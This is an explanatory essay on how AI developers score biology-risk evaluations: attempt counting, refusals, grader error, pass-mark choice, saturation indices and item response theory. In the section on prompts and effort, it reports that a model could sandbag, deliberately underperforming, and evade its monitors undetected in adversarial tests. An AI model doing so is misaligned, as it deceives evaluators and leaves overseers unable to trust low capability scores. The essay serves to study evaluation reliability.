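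Anthropic reported this score, a pass@5 of 0.720, for Claude Opus 4 on the second long-form task. If the task has several items, however, the formula doesn't give a unique success rate per attempt. An unreliable model with a 22.5% chance on every item would have a pass@5 of 72%, but so would a reliable model with gaps in its knowledge that always succeeds on 72% of the items and never on the rest.

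For the first task, Anthropic instead reported a "max of 5" score, in which the evaluator marks five attempts, perhaps with partial credit, and keeps the highest mark. Five attempts marked at 55%, 60%, 62%, 66% and 72% have a maximum of 72% and an average of 63%. If marks follow a bell curve, the best of five will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Part of that difference may be lucky marking, because picking the highest mark tends to select attempts that the evaluator marked too generously.

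The two measures are easy to confuse, and Anthropic has used both labels for the same result. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.912 on the second task is labeled "pass@5" in that model's card and "max of 5" in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. A typical attempt may have scored nearly as high if 0.912 is a maximum, but the chance of success per attempt could be as low as 38% if it is a pass@5.

For both of those models, Anthropic also ran its automated biological tests on several snapshots, meaning copies saved at different points in training, and reported the highest score from any of them. This adds a second selection to the first. If there were six equally capable snapshots with five attempts each, the highest of the 30 marks would be about two standard deviations above the average. SecureBio instead runs each model at least ten times on its own question sets and reports the mean, so the two organisations'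 scores would measure different things even if they tested the same model.

Whether to score the best of several attempts depends on whether a user can tell which attempt succeeded, and on the consequences of the failed ones. OpenAI makes this choice explicitly in its cybersecurity tests. In hacking challenges where the program reveals a secret string once the attack works, an attacker would know at once which attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. For a test on real web vulnerabilities, it reports pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, because consistency affects an attacker's costs and the chance of being noticed.

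In biology, best-of-several scores suit work that is easy to check, such as a design that software can test or a plan that an experienced scientist can read and reject. They suit laboratory protocols less well when only the experiment reveals the mistake, since each failure uses up time and materials. A novice with five plans, one of them good, may be unable to tell which one it is. If the novice picks one at random, the chance of success is back to 22.5%.

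An older OpenAI measure suits that novice better. The *GPT-4o* system card reports 69% "consensus@10" on the tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting set. This measure normally grades the model's most frequent answer in ten attempts, which anyone can find by counting, without knowing which answer is right. Pass@k instead gives credit if at least one of k attempts is correct.

A generous measure, such as scoring the best of five attempts, is sensible for ruling a capability out. If even the best attempt is poor, the model probably can't do the task, and a single poor attempt would be weaker evidence. But a high score on such a measure isn't enough to show that the model is dangerous. That also requires the success rate of a single attempt, or evidence that the likely user could recognise the good answer.

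### Refusals

When a model refuses a question, the evaluator has to decide how to count the refusal. Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the rest right. It scores 42% if refusals count as failures, 65% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 77% if they count as successes.

Whether a model beats the expert baseline can depend on how refusals are scored. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting set, GPT-5.5 Instant scores just above the expert consensus of 80% if refusals and deliberately incomplete safe answers count as successes, and below it otherwise. OpenAI publishes both scores.

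The scoring rule can also change the ranking. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, it excluded refusals from its comparison of models on World Class Bio. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and the new model 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 had refused about 16% of the questions and the new model only 4.9%. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4 would drop to about 48%, and the new model would be ahead with at least 50%.

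Leaving refusals out of a model's score is fair only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. This is doubtful because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Claude Opus 4 outscored the pre-release GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but its score is based on less than 10% of the questions because it refused the others.

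Some refusals also contain an answer. In SecureBio's test of protein-design work, the pre-release GPT-5.5 often declined the request, offered a safer alternative and then supplied much of what the original task required. On one planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks. An evaluator who discards such runs understates what a user could get from the model.

A helpful-only model avoids most of these problems. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such models "railfree" and distinguishes them from models that merely run without outside filters. A model without filters to block requests may still have learned to refuse them itself.

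A helpful-only version isn't always the strongest, however. On the first long-form task, Anthropic found that the final versions of its Claude 4 models did better than the helpful-only ones. On the second task, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4 by using a helpful-only version for the portion that the main model refused. This is a reasonable way to estimate the model's knowledge, but the score comes from a combination of models that nobody could use.

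### Prompts, tools and effort

Models often score higher when the prompt includes worked examples. The examples can show the model how to format its selection and how strict the scoring is, which helps its score without teaching it much virology. Anthropic included ten examples (10-shot prompting) when it tested Claude Opus 4 on the VCT, so an evaluator who includes none may get a lower score from the same model.

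For its agent tests, Anthropic also studies failed attempts and rewrites the prompts to address them. This makes sense if the goal is to find the most a model can do, since a determined user would also experiment. But prompts adjusted to one test may help less on other tasks. Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model may do before answering, and SecureBio tested the pre-release GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting.

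Someone seeking a model's help would also have the internet, so a test without search may understate what they could do with both. But a model with search may find the answer key or, for ProtocolQA, the correct version of the protocol. When OpenAI allowed browsing on its virology questions, it blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged run. Anthropic generally gives models search for its knowledge tests but left it out of the LAB-Bench tests of Claude Opus 4.5, so even scores within one system card can reflect different conditions.

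OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, because better prompting, longer runs or further training might improve them. A model could also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra does this uninstructed on biology tests. But the result weakens the assumption that evaluators would notice if it did, which matters most when a model is treated as safe because of a low score.

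### When the marker is wrong

Marking errors can distort average scores as well as add noise. Suppose a marker gets one verdict in ten wrong, with the same error rate for correct and incorrect answers. A model with a true score of 90% will score 82% on average, one with a true score of 50% will still score 50%, and a 10-point gap between two models will shrink to 8 points. The distortion is larger when a task passes only if every subtask is marked correct. If a marker wrongly fails 5% of correct subtasks, a flawless answer to a task with ten subtasks has only about a 60% chance of passing.

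Rubrics can also reward length, because a longer answer is more likely to include the points that earn marks. OpenAI measured this effect on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, and now adjusts scores for length. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9, but GPT-5.1 Instant's answers were almost 500 characters longer on average. After the adjustment, both models score 49.6.

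OpenAI's card mentions no such adjustment for its biology sets. Criteria that penalise wrong statements, like those in World Class Bio, offer some protection, since a model that lists every possible explanation will probably include one that is penalised. If a rubric only adds marks, a model trained to write longer answers could score higher without learning any biology.

Changing the grader can also shift scores. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores on its safety tests are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because its graders, datasets and policies change over time. The same caution applies to biology answers graded by a model. To separate progress from the effect of a new grader, a developer has to regrade the older model's answers, as Deloitte did when it updated the rubric for Anthropic's planning trial and rescored Claude Sonnet 3.7.

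## How is a pass mark chosen?

After grading a model's answers, a developer has to decide which score should change its plans. Anthropic has published more of these pass marks than its competitors, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from its system cards. Ho and Berg reviewed the field in June 2025 and found no clear risk threshold for any single biological test in the documents of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

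### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A rule-out test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the evaluator accepts that conclusion if the model scores below the rule-out threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the capability, and a score above the rule-in threshold counts as evidence that it may. Anthropic demands more of a model in a rule-in test, including consistent success, and usually needs a trial with human participants. These requirements make rule-in tests slow and difficult to run, which may be why most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

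When a model scores above a rule-out threshold, the test is no longer evidence that the model is safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, as Anthropic explains in its card for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a rule-in result isn't decisive by itself at Anthropic, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decide based on all the evidence.

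Choosing a pass mark means estimating how a model with a certain broad capability would score on a particular set of questions. No single test measures the whole capability. For Claude Opus 4, the important capability was giving significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wanted to obtain and use a biological weapon. Anthropic compares that help with what people could do using the tools of 2023.

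### Marks taken from human scores

The simplest method is to use a score that people have achieved. On the VCT, Anthropic considers the mark reached when a model, prompted to perform at its best, equals or beats the virologists' mean of 22.1%. The advantages of this mark are that it was measured, the experts answered in the same format as the model, and the figure is public.

Anthropic doesn't explain why danger should begin at the average virologist's score of 22.1%. If the worry is that a model could help novices, danger could begin at a much lower score. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1% with internet access, so a model at 15% would be below the mark and still score about three times as high as they did. A cautious threshold for ruling out danger would be closer to the novices' score. However, 22.1% is far too low to establish that a model is dangerous, because strict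 scoring holds the experts' figure down and troubleshooting is only one part of the work.

By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer use the VCT pass mark of 22.1% to rule anything out for its leading models, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it and both Claude 4 models were also above it. Anthropic was still using the mark in July 2026, when it compared it with Claude Opus 5's score of 59%.

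For LAB-Bench, Anthropic required a model to match human performance on each of four parts of the benchmark: interpreting figures, understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 did so on three but fell well short on interpreting figures, so it did not pass.

Requiring a model to reach human level on all four parts makes sense for a rule-in threshold, which should require broad ability. In a rule-out test, the same requirement can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a dangerous model had a 90% chance of reaching human level on each part, with independent results. It would reach that level on all four only 66% of the time, so the test would miss about a third of such models. The weakness that kept Claude Opus 4 below the mark may also matter less in practice than in the test, since a user could sometimes describe a figure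 in words.

OpenAI also compares its models with experts, but often uses a stricter threshold than the experts' average. It uses their consensus on its tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting set, and their 80th percentile score on TroubleshootingBench. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so one unusually good or careless participant could shift it noticeably.

The mean expert score represents a typical specialist, the 80th percentile represents a strong one, and a consensus score is closer to what a group would achieve. Models reach a higher pass mark later, so a developer that wants early warning should prefer the mean or something lower. OpenAI treats its pass marks as indicators, and crossing one does not by itself change a model's risk rating.

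### Two lines with a gap between them

For the long-form virology tasks, Anthropic calls for more testing when a score falls between its rule-out threshold of 50% and its rule-in threshold of 80%. Using two thresholds is better than using one because it allows for inconclusive results. With a single threshold at 50%, models scoring 49% and 51% would end up in different categories even though nobody could tell them apart.

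Claude Sonnet 4 had intermediate scores on both tasks, 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic used other evidence to decide its status. After long conversations with the model, Deloitte's experts rated it about the same as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Claude Opus 4, and an uplift trial supported the same conclusion.

Even with two thresholds, some models score close to one of them. On the first task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, which Anthropic described as at the rule-in threshold of 0.8, and Claude Opus 5 later scored 0.802. It is sensible to treat both as borderline, because each score is the best result from several attempts and snapshots, and a gap of about 0.01 could easily be luck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 on that task, although it does worse than Opus 4.6 on the VCT.

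Anthropic also used a lower and an upper bound for six computational biology tasks, which test whether a model could help more capable groups, such as state programmes. Outside partners, including Faculty.ai, helped choose the bounds for each task. Claude Opus 4 scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the first of Anthropic's models to exceed it on all six.

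In the earlier round, Anthropic had noticed that models could get very high scores on some tasks by remembering published results or finding them in the literature. The people who chose the bounds had assumed that a model would have to do the analysis itself. When a model can look up the answer instead, the bound becomes too easy to cross, and a score above it no longer shows that the model can do the analysis.

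### Expert judgement with no number

Some of the most influential evidence has no pass mark. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, including helpful-only versions. Anthropic asked them for a detailed report on whether releasing each model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed smaller improvements that did not seem enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

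An expert can judge which of a model's mistakes matter, and a percentage score doesn't show this. But another expert might reach a different conclusion, and outsiders can tell little from a written report about how close the decision was.

By September 2026 Anthropic was asking its experts for ratings too. On its uplift scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic reports that the biology experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

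A scale usefully shows that kind of disagreement, but it also shows how much a decision could depend on who is on the panel. Anthropic does not name a rating that would trigger action, but it notes that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading expert. A 4 therefore seems to work as an informal rule-in mark.

### The creative biology questions

SecureBio wrote another set of questions about the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms in creative ways. Anthropic uses this creative biology set as a weak proxy for the ability to develop new kinds of weapon, because testing that ability directly could produce hazardous information. Anthropic expected a model that scored poorly to be unable to help with such work, but it could not say what score should count as a pass.

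Human scores did not solve the problem of choosing a pass mark. In May 2025 nobody had measured human performance on the set, and SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already averaged 41%. SecureBio later gave part of the set to people with biology doctorates, who scored 14% in preliminary testing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have exceeded a pass mark set at human level, even though Anthropic considered the model far from able to help experts develop new biological threats.

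Anthropic compared models with each other instead. If the new models did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, it would take that as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, plus or minus 8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37%. Anthropic judged both results close enough to the older model's to draw that conclusion.

However, the answers varied a great deal between attempts. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Under the rule-out and rule-in thresholds from Anthropic's long-form tasks, the average would have ruled the capability out, while the best-of-30 score would have crossed the rule-in threshold. Anthropic prefers the average because a malicious user could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. Using the average is less cautious for a rule-out test, and a pass mark would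 have to specify which score it applied to.

Comparing models with each other can also miss the crossing of an important threshold when the changes are gradual. Anthropic calls this weakness "frog-boiling", and the later results show how it could happen.

| Model | Average score on the creative biology set |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% |
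| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.3% |

Each step is smaller than the margins of error of 8 to 10 points that Anthropic gave in 2025. An evaluator who compared each model only with the one before it could have reported no clear change four times in a row, while the score rose 19 points overall. Comparing every model with Claude Sonnet 3.7 would avoid this, but someone would still have to decide how large a rise is too large.

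In February 2026 Anthropic called the latest rise substantial but declined to treat the set as strong evidence in either direction. It based its decision on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. The list of automated tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5 five months later does not include the set.

### Why a low score reassures more than a high score alarms

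The knowledge in a virology test is probably necessary for causing harm but far from sufficient, so almost any model that could help someone cause harm would pass, along with many that couldn't. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how much a pass raises the probability that a model could help.

Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it has the capability in question. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones would pass the test. Then

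P(dangerous | pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 44%.

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 190 of the dangerous models and 240 of the harmless ones pass the test, then most of the models that pass are harmless. Of the 570 models that fail, only 10 are dangerous, which is just under 2%. A pass therefore roughly doubles the evaluator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous, while a fail cuts it to less than a tenth of the original 20%.

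If 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. The VCT's 22.1% mark is probably close to this in 2026, since a strong general-purpose model passes it whether or not it could help anyone cause harm. A fail also becomes less informative, leaving an 11% chance of danger, because so few harmless models fail that dangerous ones make up a larger share of the failures.

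A stricter mark makes a pass more informative and a fail less so. If 60% of dangerous models and only 5% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the estimate to 75%, but a fail lowers it only to about 10%. The main argument for using two marks is that no single mark is good at both identifying dangerous models and clearing harmless ones. Combining tests can also help. Passing two independent tests with the more lenient mark would raise the estimate to 71%, but models that do well on one virology test tend to do well on others, so the second pass usually adds less than that.

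How reassuring a low score is also depends on how well the evaluator ran the test. If refusals, weak prompting or deliberate underperformance made 30% of dangerous models fail the first test, instead of 5%, a model that failed would still have nearly a 10% chance of being dangerous. A low score is also less reassuring for a newer model, because evaluators have reason to start from a higher estimate of danger as models improve. If they started from 50%, and only 5% of dangerous models failed the test, a model that failed would have about a 7% chance of being dangerous.

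These rates are invented for illustration. Nobody can measure the real ones, because there is no set of models known to be dangerous on which to try the tests. A developer that sets a pass mark is guessing the real rates, even if it doesn't write the numbers down.

### What crossing a mark has changed

In May 2025, Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and kept Claude Sonnet 4 at Level 2. The published results show which tests could have separated the two models.

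| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching |
| Long-form task 1 | Below 0.50 or above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long-form task 2 | Below 0.50 or above 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Deloitte's 33 questions | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Substantially more risk in some areas | Limited improvement |

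The VCT cannot explain the decision, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also passed its mark, and Anthropic released both at Level 2. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 got the same score on Deloitte's questions. They differed on the long-form tasks, the experts' reports and the uplift trial, in which Claude Opus 4 came close enough to Anthropic's mark to cause concern. Only one of these results was above a rule-in threshold. Anthropic seems to have judged the results as a whole, which makes sense because a single pass can show so little.

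An internal team wrote up the evidence, a second internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Ho and Berg had doubts about the tests but thought the decision was largely justified. Those views are consistent if the burden of proof is on showing that a model is safe.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. According to Ho and Berg, that rating describes much the same ability as Anthropic's threshold, which is the ability to meaningfully help people with limited resources and some scientific training. Both companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had this ability.

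By 2026 Anthropic had renamed its levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

Automated tests now play little part in deciding whether a model is at CB-1. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it is more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already conservatively treated that way. Scores of 22.1% on the VCT and 0.80 on the long-form tasks remain as "benchmarks of notable capability". Claude Opus 5 reached them, scoring 0.802 and 0.872 on the long-form tasks, but its protections did not depend on these scores. Anthropic reasons that the exact threshold matters less once the safeguards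 are in place. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same change as less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds.

Whether the model reaches CB-2 is still an open question, which Anthropic examines with two automated tests it developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, models attempt a biological sequence problem that was also given to 57 people from the American job market in machine learning and biology. Anthropic considers a model notable if its average score beats the 75th percentile of those people, and sets a higher threshold at the top score. Claude Opus 5 passed the 75th percentile. Anthropic says both tests measure something necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so passing them could not by itself put the model at CB-2.

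Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5, which it judged the stronger model. One example it gives is a benign protein-design project that each model had to plan on its own within 24 hours. Claude Mythos 5 produced all 30 required designs, while an early snapshot of Claude Opus 5 failed to do so in either of two attempts. The exercise is closer to real research than answering questions is, but three runs are weak evidence for ranking two models that scored about the same on the automated tests.

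In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to the model's dual-use biology capabilities, as it had for Claude Mythos 5. Because a model can now get stricter safeguards without crossing the threshold, the choice of pass mark matters somewhat less.

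### Who sets the marks, and why readers find them hard to check

The VCT and LAB-Bench pass marks are based on public human scores. Anthropic's cards don't explain why it chose 50% and 80% on the long-form tasks, or 27 out of 33 on Deloitte's questions. For its uplift trial, Anthropic refers to a threat analysis but doesn't show it. None of these marks comes with a public argument linking the score to a particular level of real-world risk. Anthropic says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a test translates into the real world. That model could supply the argument, but the card doesn't describe it.

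Ho and Berg found Anthropic's threshold for serious additional risk in the uplift trial puzzling. It was set at five times the control group's performance. The control group scored 25%, so the model's users would have needed 125% to reach it, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

The companies that set these marks also bear the consequences when their models cross them, and some marks have become harder to cross. In one uplift trial, Anthropic consulted experts and then lowered its warning threshold for critical errors from 25% of the possible total to 10%, so a result needs fewer errors to count as a warning. Anthropic disclosed the change and gave a reason, and Claude Opus 4.6 would not have met the older mark either.

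The definition of CB-2 is more contentious. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, but now it must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a strictly harder threshold and therefore a weakening of Anthropic's policy. He seems right that it is harder, because a model could help a great deal without replacing a specialist. He also objects that the new definition treats scarce expertise as the only obstacle that counts, and says that Anthropic's policy document openly calls the change a revision while the system card presents it as a clarification.

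Developers reply that publishing rubrics and precise results, like publishing the questions, can be dangerous. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results for this reason but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accept part of this defence, but add that the right amount of disclosure depends on whether a test is meant to inform the public, change a company's behaviour or prompt governments to act.

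Secrecy is much easier to defend for rubrics and questions than for pass marks. Anthropic has already published its 80% pass mark for long-form tasks, and it could explain in general terms why it chose 80% rather than 60% without revealing anything about a virus. For example, it could state what share of harmless models it expects to pass, or what a person would still be unable to do with help from a model that scored just below the pass mark. Outside experts could then dispute those estimates without seeing the questions.

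## What does a test stop telling us near its ceiling?

People call a benchmark saturated when the best models reach the pass mark, when they match human experts, or when their scores become so similar that the test no longer shows which model is better. These events can happen at very different scores, and only the last makes the test less useful for measuring models.

### Three events with one name

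On the VCT, Anthropic's threshold is the same as the average virologist's score, 22.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 both scored well above that, but the test still distinguished between them. Their 10-point gap on 322 questions is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation without using human scores, which are often missing or measured inconsistently. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to its ceiling, the highest score it can show. If the leading models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

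A stagnated test may become useful again when a better kind of model arrives. Akhtar and colleagues give reasoning models and models with tools as examples. On a saturated test, a better model has almost no room to score higher. Stagnation also has more possible causes than saturation, including noisy scoring, an insensitive test, and a real limit that all current models share.

Models that converge near the ceiling of a good test may have mastered the task. A saturated virology test would still support the claim that the leading models have the knowledge it covers. But it would be little use for showing that a new model is no more capable than its predecessor, which is the kind of argument Anthropic made from its creative biology set.

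### An index of saturation

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce. They begin with the standard error of each model's score s, written as a fraction:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n_eff), where n_eff = n^α.

Here n is the number of questions, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of test size. With the default, α = 0.5, a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. The next step combines the errors of the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

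SE_gap = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).

Dividing the gap by its error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_gap, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values above 0.9 very high. Of the 60 text-only benchmarks they examined, 29 scored at least 0.7, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

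An invented example shows how much depends on α. On a test of 322 questions, the best model scores 61% and the fifth-best 55%.

| α | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 69.7 points | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 18 | 16.4 points | 0.88 | High |
| 1 | 322 | 3.9 points | 0.09 | Low |

The models and their answers are the same in every row, so only a modelling choice changes the verdict. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label, but their ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for finding the more saturated tests in a large collection than for deciding whether one test is saturated.

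They chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated. But a very large test can separate models with similar scores. For a single test, α = 1 gives the ordinary standard error for independent questions. Questions that share material carry less information than independent ones, but they would have to overlap enormously for 322 of them to carry only as much information as 18 independent questions.

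Even at α = 1, a low index doesn't prove that the models differ. If five equally capable models each took a different set of 322 questions of this difficulty, the best and worst scores would differ by about 6.4 points on average by chance. A 6-point gap would then be no evidence of a real difference, but the label would still be "low saturation". Akhtar and colleagues also give a separate criterion, which counts models as alike if R is below 1.96. In the example, R is 1.55 at α = 1, so the models count as alike despite the low index.

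All the models answer the same questions, but the index doesn't account for this. Suppose the best and fifth-best models get different results on only 20% of the questions: the best model alone is right on 13% of all questions, and the fifth-best alone is right on 7%. The standard error of their gap then falls to about 2.5 points, and R rises to 2.4. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if an evaluator had chosen these two models in advance, but weaker evidence if the evaluator chose them because they came first and fifth. This calculation requires each model's result on each question, not just total scores.

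The formula also uses the best observed score in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so five models clustered near 30% can have as high an index as five clustered near 95%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the lower cluster stagnation. If the leading models in the invented example really are indistinguishable, a ceiling of 86% would mean the test has stagnated, while a ceiling of 63% would mean it has saturated.

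### Why a high score carries less information

Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods from educational testing, explains why tests lose power near the top. It separates the ability of the test-taker from the properties of each question. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the probability of a right answer is

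P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

θ is the test-taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, P, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%. The discrimination, a, measures how steeply P rises with ability around that point.

For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% chance of success. Each model is one unit more able than the last, but the gains in success rate shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7. A chart of scores would show progress slowing even though ability had risen at a constant rate.

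Smaller gains would do no harm if the scores became precise enough to detect them. Scores do become more precise near the top, but not fast enough, and Fisher information shows by how much. It measures how sharply an answer narrows down the estimate of ability. Let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of θ, which measures how well a given ability fits that answer, is

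ln L = u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P).

The slope of the ability curve is dP/dθ = aP(1 − P), so the derivative of ln L with respect to θ simplifies to a(u − P). Fisher information is the variance of that derivative. Since u has variance P(1 − P), the information from one question is

I = a²P(1 − P).

Hofmann and colleagues note that a question gives the most information about a model's ability when that ability equals the question's difficulty, where the information is a²/4 and a is the question's discrimination. At that point, doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. An evaluator learns little from a question if they can already predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

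With n similar questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(nI), where I = P(1 − P) is the information from each question. I falls from 0.25 when a model answers 50% correctly to 0.0475 when it answers 95% correctly. This is a factor of about 5.3, so an evaluator would need about 530 questions at 95% to match the precision of 100 questions at 50%.

The next table splits this loss into its two parts, for 100 questions with a = 1.

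| Score | Standard error of the score | Points gained per unit of ability | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 16 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 4.75 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As a score rises from 50% to 95%, its error falls by a factor of 2.3, but the number of points gained per unit of ability falls by a factor of 5.3. The uncertainty in ability is the error divided by the points per unit, so it grows by a factor of 2.3. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so the test would need 2.3², or 5.3, times as many questions to measure ability as precisely as it did at 50%.

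This is a problem for developers who compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose the new model is half a unit more able, and both take 322 questions with a = 1. In the middle of the scale, the score rises from 50% to 62%, a gain of more than three standard errors. Near the top, the same improvement raises the score from 95.3% to 97.1%, a gain of only 1.2 standard errors. A developer could correctly report no clear change in the scores even if the new model were considerably more able.

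Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and the most informative ones change as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model's progress through training and measured how much information each question provided in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The most informative questions shifted from the easiest to the hardest over the course of training. A test on which models score 95% may therefore still have a few questions that distinguish between them. But a model that scores 95% on 322 questions makes only 16 mistakes, so any comparison between top models depends on a small part of the test.

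IRT has its own weaknesses when applied to language models. Testing companies can calibrate questions on large samples of people, while Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that question parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. The estimates could be even less precise for a private virology test that few developers have run.

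A single ability score also implies that a more able model has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which questions they do well on. A model that reads photographs well but knows less virology might get the same score as one that knows more virology but reads photographs less well. Their equal scores would hide a difference that matters for judging risk, even if the test was far from its ceiling.

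### The ceiling lies below 100%

These calculations assume that the answer key is right. If it isn't, even a model with perfect knowledge scores below 100%. Multiple-select scoring makes the loss worse, because one wrong entry in the key is enough to fail a perfect answer. If the key is wrong for 3% of statements, and the errors fall at random, a model with perfect knowledge would score 0.97⁵, or about 86%, on five-statement questions. With ten statements per question, it would score about 74%.

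Errors lower the ceiling less when they cluster in a few questions. If every statement in a faulty question were wrong, the same 3% error rate for statements would leave the ceiling at 97%. To calculate the ceiling, an auditor therefore needs to know both the error rate and how the errors are distributed across questions.

Errors in the answer key also narrow the gaps between scores below the ceiling. If a question counts as correct only when all five of its statements are judged correctly, an expert who judges 95% of statements correctly scores 77% with a perfect key, 23 points below a perfect expert. When the key is wrong on 3% of statements, the perfect expert scores 86% and the other expert about 67%, so the gap shrinks to 19 points.

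A model can be much closer to a test's ceiling than its score suggests. If faulty answer keys make 14% of questions impossible to get right, a model that scores 80% has answered 93% of the sound questions correctly. By the IRT formula, the test then carries only about a third of the information that a score of 80% would normally imply. A ceiling can also put a rule-in threshold out of reach. If the ceiling is 74%, no model could honestly cross a threshold of 80%, however dangerous it was.

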